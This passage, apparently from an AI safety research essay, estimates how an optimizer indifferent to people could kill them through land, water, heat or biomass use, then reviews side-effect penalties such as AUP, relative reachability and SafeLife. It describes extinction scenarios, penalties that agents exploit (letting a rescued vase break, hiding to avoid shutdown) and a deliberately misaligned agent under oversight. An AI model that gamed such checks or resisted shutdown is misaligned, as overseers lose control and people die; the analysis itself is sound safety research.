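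People also do most of the work of expanding production. Denain and Rivière calculate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. Building the factories would take around 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000, not counting the people who mine the metal or make the reducers. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at the fastest, and two years or more in most Western countries. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

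These figures assume that human engineers and managers are in charge. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only once many capable robots are already at work. So for now, any system that needs industrial-scale machinery has to get it through the economy.

Binder doesn't think a few tasks that only people can do would slow growth much. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is reasonable if people want the growth, but if a system is taking their land, they can stop it by refusing to do that task from the first day.

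An optimizer that knows about people could try to keep them working by paying them or lying to them. One that doesn't know about people would find only that the reducers had stopped arriving. It might redesign its robots to use fewer reducers. Whether it could learn to overcome interference in general, without representing the people behind it, is a separate question.

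## Whether people would die for their atoms or from loss of habitat

Suppose an optimizer gets past people's resistance and its machinery begins to spread across the Earth. In Yudkowsky's sentence, people die because that machinery can use the atoms in their bodies. They could also die because the machinery takes or spoils their land, water, air or climate. Some arithmetic suggests that the loss of habitat would kill them first.

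### What a body is worth

The fat and protein in a 66-kilogram man contain about 144,000 kilocalories, or 6 × 10⁸ joules, according to *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic*. If all 8.2 billion people held that much, the total would be 5 × 10¹⁸ joules (a slight overestimate, since children hold less). The Earth intercepts about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so an optimizer that collected all of it would get the same energy in about half a minute. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10²⁰ joules. At that rate, the energy in all human bodies combined would last about three days.

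Each human body holds about 167 kilowatt-hours of energy. If the machinery used more than that to find, catch and process a person, it would lose energy overall.

The materials in a body are a better reason to take it, though still a weak one. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) compares the elements in the human body with those in the Earth's crust. Carbon makes up 23% of the body by weight but only 0.03% of the crust, so a body is about 700 times richer in carbon. But all people together contain only 0.06 billion of the 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things, or about one part in 9,000, according to estimates in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018). Freitas puts the carbon dissolved in the oceans at another 38,000 billion tonnes.

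People's bodies would be a negligible source of material for an optimizer that needed only mass. At an average of 50 kilograms each, people weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms altogether. Freitas's figures for carbon in rock imply that the crust, down to 50 kilometres, weighs about 3 × 10²² kilograms, or 75 billion times as much.

The biosphere as a whole is a more useful source of energy. Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015), in *Human domination of the biosphere*, estimate that living matter stores 1.9 × 10²² joules, about as much energy as the Earth intercepts from the Sun in 30 hours. Freitas's estimate is about five times higher, roughly six days of sunlight, because he assumed twice as much living carbon and gave moist tissue the energy content of wood. (Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure of ten days compares the living matter on a patch of land with only the sunlight reaching that patch.)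 Even by the lowest estimate, this energy would supply today's world economy for about 30 years. A new system with few solar collectors might well have reason to take it, as Soares argued.

The sentence about atoms can be right about an optimizer's incentives and still be a poor guide to how people would die. An optimizer that eventually uses all the matter at the Earth's surface will use people's atoms too, but it has no particular reason to start with them, and few people would still be alive once it had taken the farms and forests.

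### Land, water and air

People have already transformed about 83% of the Earth's ice-free land and use more than 56% of its accessible fresh water, according to Schramski and colleagues. If a new industry used as much fresh water as people do now, total use would exceed the accessible supply.

Competition for land is mostly competition for sunlight. Plants on land add about 0.43 kilograms of carbon per square metre each year, which stores energy at an average rate of about half a watt. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that the same square metre receives about 116 watts of sunlight on average. A solar panel that turned a fifth of this into electricity would supply 23 watts, nearly 50 times as much as the plants store. An optimizer seeking energy will therefore prefer panels to crops unless something else makes the crops valuable to it.

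Covering all the land on Earth with such panels would supply about 180 times as much energy as people use today. An industry that started at today's energy use and doubled it every year would need that much in seven and a half years, and people would run out of food well before the panels covered all the farmland.

Suffocation is much less likely. Freitas estimates that burning every living thing on the planet would use up only about 0.5% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Poisoning the air is easier than using up its oxygen because a small amount of a toxic gas can be enough, as it was when cyanobacteria released oxygen into the ancient atmosphere.

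### How much heat the planet can lose

Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, even if it does something useful first. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

Averaged over the whole surface, day and night, about 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre at the top of the atmosphere. The Earth reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the remaining 238 watts. It stays at a steady temperature by radiating the same amount, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If machinery adds *Q* watts per square metre and nothing else changes, the old temperature *T* and the new one *T*′ are related by

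*T*′/*T* = (1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4).

Adding heat equal to a tenth of the absorbed sunlight, or about 24 watts per square metre, raises the temperature by 2.4%. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvins, which would warm by about 6 °C. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) applies the formula to the average surface temperature of 288 kelvins, which gives about 7 °C. Neither figure includes feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which would trap more heat.

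People's energy use currently releases about 0.04 watts per square metre, so it would have to grow about 600-fold to reach 24 watts. If it doubled every year, roughly the fastest growth Binder calculated for automated industry using 2017 production methods, this would take a little over nine years. At 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use almost tenfold each century, it would take about 280 years.

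Balbi and Lingam collect three temperature thresholds from earlier research. Their formula gives the energy use needed to reach each one:

| Surface warming | Expected effect | Extra heat per square metre | Energy use compared with today | Time if use doubles yearly | Time at 2.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | A rise this large, if rapid, might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide | 20 watts | 500 times | 9 years | 270 years |
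| 12 °C | Heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals | 42 watts | 1,100 times | 10 years | 310 years |
| 42 °C | The planet could begin losing its water to space | 172 watts | 4,300 times | 12 years | 370 years |

If energy use doubles every year, it goes from the first threshold to the last in about three years. The temperature would lag because the oceans absorb a lot of heat. At 24 watts per square metre, warming just the top hundred metres of the ocean by 6 °C would take at least two years. Energy use could therefore pass a lethal level before the warming became noticeable in the weather.

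Today's AI is very far from this limit. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports a newer projection of about 1,000. Either amount, spread over the Earth's surface, is about 0.0002 watts per square metre, or about 1/100,000 of the 24 watts. To reach the limit, data centres would have to double their consumption about 17 more times, which would take around 85 years at the pace projected for 2025 to 2030.

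Greenhouse gases would cause trouble sooner than waste heat. The greenhouse gases people have added to the atmosphere already trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much heat as their machines release. Schramski and colleagues estimate that recoverable fossil fuels contain less than 4 × 10²² joules. An economy that ran on these fuels and doubled its energy use every year would exhaust them in about six years, and most of their carbon would be in the air or the oceans before waste heat became the main problem.

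The simple formula agrees fairly well with more detailed work. For an added 1.2 watts per square metre, it predicts 0.36 °C of warming, while the climate simulations that Balbi and Lingam compare it with produced 0.44 to 0.54 °C. They also cite Chaisson's rough 2008 estimate of about 10 °C after 350 years of growth like today's, while the formula gives about 12 °C with growth of 2% a year. Balbi and Lingam conclude that even 1% annual growth would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

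All these figures assume that the energy comes from a source that would otherwise not release it, such as nuclear fuel. Solar power adds heat only where panels absorb light that the Earth would have reflected. If panels reflect 10% of the light and the surface they replace reflected 30%, then 22% of the energy they absorb is additional heat. Balbi and Lingam's formula treats all the absorbed energy as usable, so solar power appears to add only a fifth to a quarter as much heat as nuclear power. However, if only 20% of the absorbed energy becomes electricity, each watt of electricity adds about 1.1 watts of heat, and much of the advantage disappears.

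An optimizer's choice of energy source would influence how people die. With solar panels on the ground, it would take their farmland long before it reached 600 times today's energy use. With nuclear fusion, it could leave the farmland in place but overheat it. If it put its collectors and computers in space, it might do neither, although enough collectors would block the sunlight reaching Earth.

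The heat would also impair the optimizer's own machines, but probably not soon enough to protect people. The theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information rises in proportion to absolute temperature, so 7 °C of warming would raise it by only about 2.4%. Many machines can work at temperatures that would kill a person within hours.

Some descriptions of the danger involve far more damage than it would take to kill people. Redwood Research's notes mention AIs boiling the oceans as a by-product of industrial expansion. Heating and evaporating all that water would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. Industry using 600 times as much energy as today would need more than 9,000 years to release that much heat, even if none escaped into space.

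### Machines that eat the biosphere

Freitas considered a case in which people would die for their atoms. In it, microscopic robots, which nobody has built, copy themselves out of living matter. Drexler had described this danger in his book *Engines of Creation*, and people often call it "gray goo". Freitas supposed that a basic robot would contain about 70 million atoms and copy itself every 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the copying, a single robot's descendants could use up the carbon in the biosphere in about two hours.

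The robots would have to spread as well as multiply. Robots drifting on the wind from one place at ten metres per second would take about a month to cover the planet, though releasing them in many places at once would remove most of the delay. Waste heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumed that the robots would release 100 million joules for each kilogram they converted. If the last stage took about 20 months, this heat would warm the Earth by about 4 °C, and if it took 12 days, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water.

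Freitas's slow case fits the waste-heat limit fairly closely. His robots would release about 20 watts per square metre, or 500 times the heat from people's energy use today. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives nearly 6 °C of warming for that much heat. Freitas got a lower figure because he assumed that the Earth absorbs all the sunlight that reaches it, which makes the robots' heat a smaller share of the total.

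Energy is another obstacle. Turning 550 billion tonnes of living carbon into robots at 100 million joules per kilogram would take about 5.5 × 10²² joules, nearly three times the energy Schramski and colleagues find in all living matter. Freitas acknowledged that the robots might not be able to finish on chemical energy alone. They could also use sunlight, but that would slow them down.

He concluded that people watching for the heat could detect the robots early and destroy them. He also thought that robots able to digest every kind of living thing were very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing them would take long, deliberate effort. This is some reassurance about laboratory accidents, but less about an optimizer that is good at design. The robots themselves would need no representation of people, since they would use a person like any other source of carbon. Without one, though,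 they would have no way to respond if people started hunting them.

### Extinction as a by-product of industry

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a slower and less exotic route. They classify ways that AI could kill all or almost all people according to who intends the killing, and their first category covers cases where nobody does. They illustrate it with a story, which they offer as something to prevent, not as a forecast.

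In the story, language models take over business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common starting in 2027. Many people regard the robots as friends, and some countries give them legal rights. In 2030, robots begin joining the workforce as legal persons, and they soon become the world's main producers and consumers. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines increases in some places. Within a few years of the world giving up on agriculture, most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects.

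No system in the story is trying to produce this outcome. If a field earns $300 a year under wheat and $3,000 under panels, an owner who cares only about income will switch to panels. As others do the same, wheat becomes scarce and its price rises, until a wheat field also earns $3,000 and the switching stops. The higher price protects the remaining wheat fields only as long as somebody can pay it, and the people in the story have lost their incomes to robots. Each owner is maximizing profit, and together they act much like one optimizer that is indifferent to people. The robots know a great deal about people, but people affect how land is used only through what they can pay.

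When some people in the story protest violently, machines kill them "as pests", which is surely deliberate, even if the famine isn't. The robots also pledge to donate their earnings to charity, which makes the famine harder to explain. Schramski and colleagues report that supplying the world's food takes 15 to 30% of current energy use. In an economy 100 times as large, the same amount of energy would be 0.15 to 0.3% of the total, which a fairly small charity could afford. The story therefore makes sense only if the robots value charity but don't use their donations to feed hungry people.

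Its dates also look too early, given current robot production. But the economic mechanism requires only that machines can outbid people for land and that governments allow this to continue. It doesn't depend on the dates, or even on humanoid robots.

### What people have done to other species

People have already done something similar to other species. Schramski and colleagues report that people have transformed most of the land, taken over about 40% of its plant growth, and reduced the total mass of living things by around 45%. They put the current extinction rate at 100 to 1,000 times the average before people existed.

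The decline of wild mammals is an especially close parallel to the argument about resources. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of wild mammals has fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level, while the mass of all mammals has risen about fourfold because people and their livestock now far outweigh the wild ones. People redirected the land's food to the animals they had a use for, much as the valley planner redirects plots to ore and energy.

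People have killed some animals for their bodies. Whaling and other hunting at sea cut the mass of marine mammals to about a fifth of what it had been. People also contributed to the disappearance of around half of all large land mammal species between 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. Hunters wanted those animals for meat, hides or oil, and a machine has no obvious use for these. If it needed only carbon, it could get far more from trees than from people.

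The extinction record has serious limits as evidence about people's prospects. The extinction rate includes species lost to hunting and overfishing as well as land conversion, so it doesn't isolate the effect of lost habitat. Even a very high rate can also leave most species alive for a long time. If one species in a million died out each year before people, the current rate would be between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year, or roughly 1 to 10% in a century. Many species have survived on the remaining land or in the altered landscape.

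That survival depends partly on people's demands levelling off. The world's population should stabilize at around 9 to 11 billion towards the end of this century, according to *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere*, and many people want to keep some wild places. An open-ended optimizer indifferent to people wouldn't stop at 83% of the land for either reason. But people, unlike other animals, can move their farms indoors, build shelters or attack the machinery.

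### Who could survive

If people lost part of their habitat, nearly all of them could die without humanity going extinct. Before agriculture, hunting and gathering supported only a few million people. If machines took all the farmland but left enough wild land and sea for hunting and gathering, fewer than one in 1,000 of the people alive today could survive that way, and few people know how.

The effects of heat would be just as uneven. At 12 °C of warming, large parts of the Earth might be too hot for people, but the coldest regions could still be habitable. People who fish on polar coasts might outlive almost everyone in the tropics, if the fish survived too.

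Growing food indoors would take a lot of energy. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If lamps and crops turned 1% of the electricity supplied into food energy, each person would need 10,000 watts. A shelter for 1,000 people would need ten megawatts, which a small power station could supply. Feeding everyone this way would take about four times the world's present energy supply, but less than 1% of what an industry at the waste-heat limit would use. An optimizer indifferent to people would still supply that energy only if it expected something in return.

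People might therefore have to build and defend the shelters themselves. An optimizer that knew about the shelters could cut off their power, or leave them alone if attacking them weren't worth the effort. One unaware of people wouldn't search for the shelters, but it might dig through one to reach the ore underneath. The survivors would also need to keep replacing lamps, pumps and reactor parts, and the factories that make these depend on far more than 1,000 people.

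## Whether penalties on side effects protect people the system does not represent

Much of the damage that would kill people as industry spread could be detected without measuring anything about people. For example, lakes would fall, the air would warm, and solar panels would replace wheat. Designers could therefore leave people out of the objective and penalize change itself, hoping that a system that keeps the world roughly as it was will also keep its inhabitants alive. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested having an agent assume that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. It listed choosing a baseline, the state from which to measure change, as one of the difficulties.

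### The air pressure in Dhaka

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the score

*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* is its success at its task, *R* is the size of its impact on the world, and *μ* sets how heavily impact counts. They want *u* to have an upper limit that the AI can come close to without much difficulty. Otherwise a large enough gain in *u* could pay for any amount of damage.

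Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they send the starting signal through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. Let *X* be the event that the signal gets through. They then describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* is one combination of values, a possible measure of impact is

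*R* = max |P(*V* | *X*) − P(*V* | not *X*)|,

the largest difference the AI's presence makes to the probability of any combination.

Penalizing changes to a large set of variables could protect people the AI knows nothing about. The variables don't need careful definitions. The Shanghai stock exchange, for example, could be represented by the signal on a particular wire. If everyone in Shanghai died, the signal would stop, and an AI whose model contained wires but no people would still count that as an impact. But the AI could also avoid that penalty by replacing the traders with a machine that put similar numbers on the wire. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an extremely powerful AI might be able to set the variables to any values. They rely on the number of variables to stop the AI before it becomes that powerful.

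The formula itself also has a weakness. Suppose the readings are spread evenly over a million combinations if the AI is off, and over a million different combinations if it is on. No combination is possible in both cases, yet *R* is only one in a million. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would give 2, the highest possible value. (Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as an example.)

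Under another of their measures, an AI has low impact if its presence would be hard to detect later, perhaps after 50 years. They compare such an AI to a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record survives. But a remote village might also disappear without leaving much of a record, so this measure might not protect the people who live there.

### Draining a lake

Later proposals measure what an agent could still do after acting. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. At each step, the agent's task reward falls by *β* times

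*d*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = (1/*N*) Σ max(*ρ*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *ρ*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0).

Here *s*ₜ is the current state, *s*′ₜ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all *N* states *s*. The reachability *ρ*(*x*; *y*) is the highest expected value of *γ*ᵏ, where *k* is the number of steps from *x* to *y* and *γ* is a discount rate of at most 1. The weight *β* serves the same purpose as *μ*. If all 100 states stay reachable when the system does nothing, but draining a lake makes 40 of them permanently unreachable, the penalty without discounting is 0.4.

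Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals. In the version from Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent's reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

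*R*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ*/*n*) Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward, *n* is the number of auxiliary goals, *λ* is the penalty weight, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the largest discounted total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued only that goal.

Suppose doing nothing leaves two auxiliary goals worth 10 and 8. Draining the lake exposes ore, which raises the first to 14, and removes water, which lowers the second to 3. The changes are 4 and 5, an average of 4.5. If draining the lake adds 3 to the task reward, the agent refuses only when the penalty, 4.5*λ*, is more than 3, which requires *λ* to exceed two thirds. The 2019 version divides the total change by the goals' total value if the agent does nothing, which gives 9/18, or 0.5, so *λ* would have to exceed 6 for the agent to refuse.

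AUP penalizes the rise from 10 to 14 as much as it would an equal fall. Counting gains matters for resource acquisition because an agent that seized a power station would be better placed to pursue nearly any goal. AUP therefore directly penalizes gaining power, roughly as the theorems about power define it. Relative reachability in its usual form counts only losses. If AUP did the same, the average for the lake would be 2.5, and the agent would drain it at any weight below 1.2.

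Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind when they chose to penalize gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses. An agent that hides in a factory to avoid being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

### A village that costs nothing to remove

If there is a village on the shore and removing it leaves the auxiliary goals at 10 and 8, the penalty is zero, and the agent removes the village for even the smallest gain in task reward. Raising *λ* doesn't help, because it multiplies a penalty of zero.

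Whether this happens depends on what the agent's model contains. A planner whose model omits people might still represent their houses as brick. Random auxiliary goals will often assign different rewards to standing brick and bare ground, so demolishing the houses changes the auxiliary values and incurs a penalty, which gives the village some protection. But if the planner poisons the well and leaves the houses standing, its model may predict the same state as if it had done nothing. The penalty is then zero for every auxiliary goal defined over the model's states, so adding more of these goals does not help.

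Even the protection for brick may be weak. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can certainly get from either of two states to the other within *k* steps, then no goal with rewards between 0 and 1 can differ in value between them by more than

(1 − *γ*ᵏ)/(1 − *γ*).

If *γ* is 0.996 and a change takes *k* = 10 steps to undo, the penalty is about 4% of the largest possible total. This is sensible for moving crates, which an agent can put back. But a planner that can rebuild a house in ten steps may treat demolishing the village as a small, reversible change, because its model doesn't record that the residents can't be brought back.

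An agent that represents people but gives them no weight is easier to restrain than one that does not represent them. Its model distinguishes a world where the residents are alive from one where they are dead, and the agent can't bring them back. Many random goals will be sensitive to that difference, even though none of them was written to protect anybody. The penalty may still be too small, but in this case the designers can increase it by raising *λ*.

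It is less clear how often designers would face a system that is completely ignorant of people. *Thoughts on Human Models* lists impact measures among the safety methods that don't require a model of people. It adds that these measures make most sense for agents operating directly in the real world, and that such agents will probably need a model of people anyway.

### What the experiments found

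The early tests used gridworlds, simple grids of a few dozen squares. In one, an agent had to push a box aside to reach a goal. Every push was irreversible, so a penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline was at its maximum wherever the box went, and the agent got the box permanently stuck in a corner. With relative reachability or AUP, the agent took a slightly longer route and pushed the box somewhere it could still be moved.

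Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five gridworlds, with 30 random auxiliary goals. The full version, which used a model to look several steps ahead, passed all five tests. Relative reachability passed three, and an agent with no penalty passed two. In one test, a person paced back and forth across the agent's path. The unpenalized agent bumped into the person, while the AUP agent went around. The AUP agent had no concept of a person, but its model included the figure on the grid, so the random goals could depend on that figure. In the box test, as few as five random goals were enough for AUP to pass.

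SafeLife, introduced in Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), is a much harder test. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. The benchmark separately measures how much the agent disturbs green patterns that are worth no points, by comparing the outcome with what would have happened had it done nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley tried penalizing the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value, but safety was "still quite poor". When the penalty was weighted heavily, the agent did almost nothing.

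In 2020, Turner and colleagues ran AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. To get that goal, they trained a neural network to compress what an agent saw while moving at random into one number.

| Task | Side effects, relative to the same learner without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
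| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These are good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells, but an agent that destroyed 39% as many villages would still destroy a lot of them. The simple penalty on changed cells reduced side effects more than AUP did in two of the tasks, though it earned less reward. AUP performed worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, for reasons Turner and colleagues couldn't explain.

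No one seems to have published an attempt to reproduce the SafeLife results. Later work has mostly reused parts of the method. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) uses SafeLife's measurements of side effects to train a separate safety agent that carries over between tasks. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing, as AUP does, but penalizes only negative effects. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses the same baselines while looking for a standard for judging an agent's performance, and notes that the side-effects literature uses them instead to constrain behaviour.

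### What counts as doing nothing

The simplest baseline for a side-effect penalty is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Because eating the sushi is irreversible, an agent penalized with either relative reachability or AUP took the dish off the belt, although this didn't help it reach its own goal any faster. So a penalty that doesn't mention people can give an agent a reason to harm them. On a larger scale, such an agent might protect a forest from villagers who need firewood.

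Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves that problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this comparison caused another problem in a second test, where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase kept counting as an impact. The agent collected its reward, put the vase back on the belt and let it break. A program that earned its reward by saving a village from a flood might similarly let the village flood afterward.

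AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to break it afterward. This comparison can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whatever the agent does next, so by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The usual fix is to predict what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing further, and to compare that with what would happen if it did nothing from that moment on.

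Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a problem with this repair. In their example, an agent has to open its front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. They recommend running the baseline from the start of the task instead, the same arrangement that led the other agent to put its vase back on the belt.

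Closing the door and replacing the vase both undo what the agent has done. People want the door closed but don't want the vase replaced, and a penalty defined without reference to what people want can't easily distinguish the two.

The 2020 method rewards an agent for remaining able to complete randomly chosen future tasks, but only those that would also have been achievable by default. In the gridworlds where this reward could be calculated exactly, it eliminated side effects without making the agent interfere with the sushi. The exact calculation ran out of memory on the largest gridworld, where a neural network's approximation left about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the reward.

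A penalty measured against doing nothing can also fail when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of driving on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so the penalty for spilling coffee in it is zero. Suppose a program runs a desert village's only water pump. At every moment, doing nothing would leave the village without water, so poisoning the water may count as a very small change. The designers could choose a better default, such as keeping the pump running, but they would have to know that somebody depends on it.

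### Setting the weight

Even with a good baseline, the penalty needs a suitable weight. In the 2019 gridworlds, an AUP agent with *λ* above 1 never ended an episode by reaching its goal. In SafeLife, a final weight of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had already considered this and thought it unsafe, because a single step down might take the agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. In the lake example, suppose digging a well also adds 3 to the task reward but changes the auxiliary goals by an average of 0.5. Any weight between two thirds and 6 allows the well and protects the lake. If the useful project is instead a canal that changes them by 5, the agent won't build it until *λ* falls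 below 0.6, and by then it would already drain the lake, so no weight allows the canal and protects the lake.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight as the agent works. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from separate overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and update the weight after every action:

new *λ* = *λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*).

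Here *ℓ* is the loss from the last action, from 0 to 1, *α* is the average loss the user will tolerate, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. If *α* is 0.05, one complete failure raises the weight by as much as 19 harmless actions lower it. They prove that the average loss eventually falls to *α* or below if a high enough weight makes the agent safe. In their tests, weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent.

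This might protect a village even if the agent has no representation of people, because an overseer could have one. But somebody has to notice and report each loss, and a guarantee about the average is little use when one loss could be an entire village.

### Useful work that changes a great deal

Limiting a system's impact also limits the good it can do. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine using a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A low-impact AI wouldn't aim the laser, since saving the world is a large impact. They propose using two AIs, each designed to consider only worlds where the other is switched off. One outputs the laser's horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each AI calculates that its coordinate would be useless alone and therefore harmless, but together the coordinates aim the laser correctly. The scheme fails if either AI can detect that the other is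 running.

They also consider exempting the AI's message from the penalty. The penalty would still block other routes to influence, but the message itself could be dangerous. If the valley planner's layout were exempt, the penalty would not discourage a layout that puts pits where the town is.

These exemptions work because the designers know exactly which large change they want. That is realistic for an asteroid, but harder for curing cancer or reorganizing an economy, where benefits and damage spread in many directions. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews these proposals and still describes low impact as hard to formalize.

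Small impacts can also add up. Suppose a lake's level naturally varies by 3% a year, and each of 100 AIs takes 1% of the water. One AI's share is hard to distinguish from the natural variation, so each may count as having low impact, but together they can empty the lake. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to what the others do, and admit that this is a patch. They warn that people stop patching an idea when they run out of reasons to think it unsafe, which may happen well before it is safe.

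### Reading preferences from the state of the world

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, instead use the condition of a place as evidence of what people want, since people have usually been living there before a robot arrives. If a vase in the middle of the floor is still unbroken, somebody has probably been walking around it.

Suppose a person who cares about the vase would leave it intact 95% of the time, and one who doesn't care would do so 25% of the time. If the robot initially considers both equally likely, finding the vase intact raises the probability that the person cares to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.25), or about 79%.

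The actual method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, does this for many features at once. It assumes the person was pursuing a reward *θ* · *f*(*s*), where *f*(*s*) lists the features of a state, such as the number of broken vases, and *θ* gives each feature a weight. It accounts for every sequence of actions that could have led to the state *s*₀ the robot finds, then chooses the weights that maximize P(*s*₀ | *θ*). The robot adds the resulting reward to the one its designers specified.

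Shah and colleagues compared this with relative reachability. Both avoided breaking a vase and a toy train. But when the train needed a new battery that nobody had told the robot to install, relative reachability treated installing it as a side effect and let the train stop. The robot that had inferred the person's preferences kept the train running. It also worked out from a basket of apples that the person wanted apples picked, without any instruction to pick them. (They aren't sure this is desirable, since the robot might do an inferred task instead of the one it was given.)

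This method has to simulate someone making choices, so it can't begin with an optimizer wholly ignorant of people. *Thoughts on Human Models* mentions it as a way of using information about human preferences latent in the world. But the simulation produces only a list of weights, which designers could give to a planner whose own model contains lakes and houses but no people. The planner would then have a reason to leave the lake full.

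The state of the world is good evidence of what people want only where they could have changed it. If the villagers have owned a pump for 50 years and the lake is still full, they probably want it full, but a full lake is almost no evidence of that if they never had a pump. In one test, a vase stood nowhere near the person's route, so the robot inferred no preference about it and walked straight through it. When the robot didn't know where the person had started, it considered more routes the person could have taken, including some that would have broken the vase, and so it avoided the vase.

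The experiments also gave the robot a complete model of its world and a handwritten list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed much of this help by using neural networks to work backwards from what a simulated robot observed. The algorithm could reproduce a specific skill from a single state.

Even if it learned better features, the method would still miss things people need but never had to arrange. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen. People want it in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the method wouldn't infer that they want it to stay.
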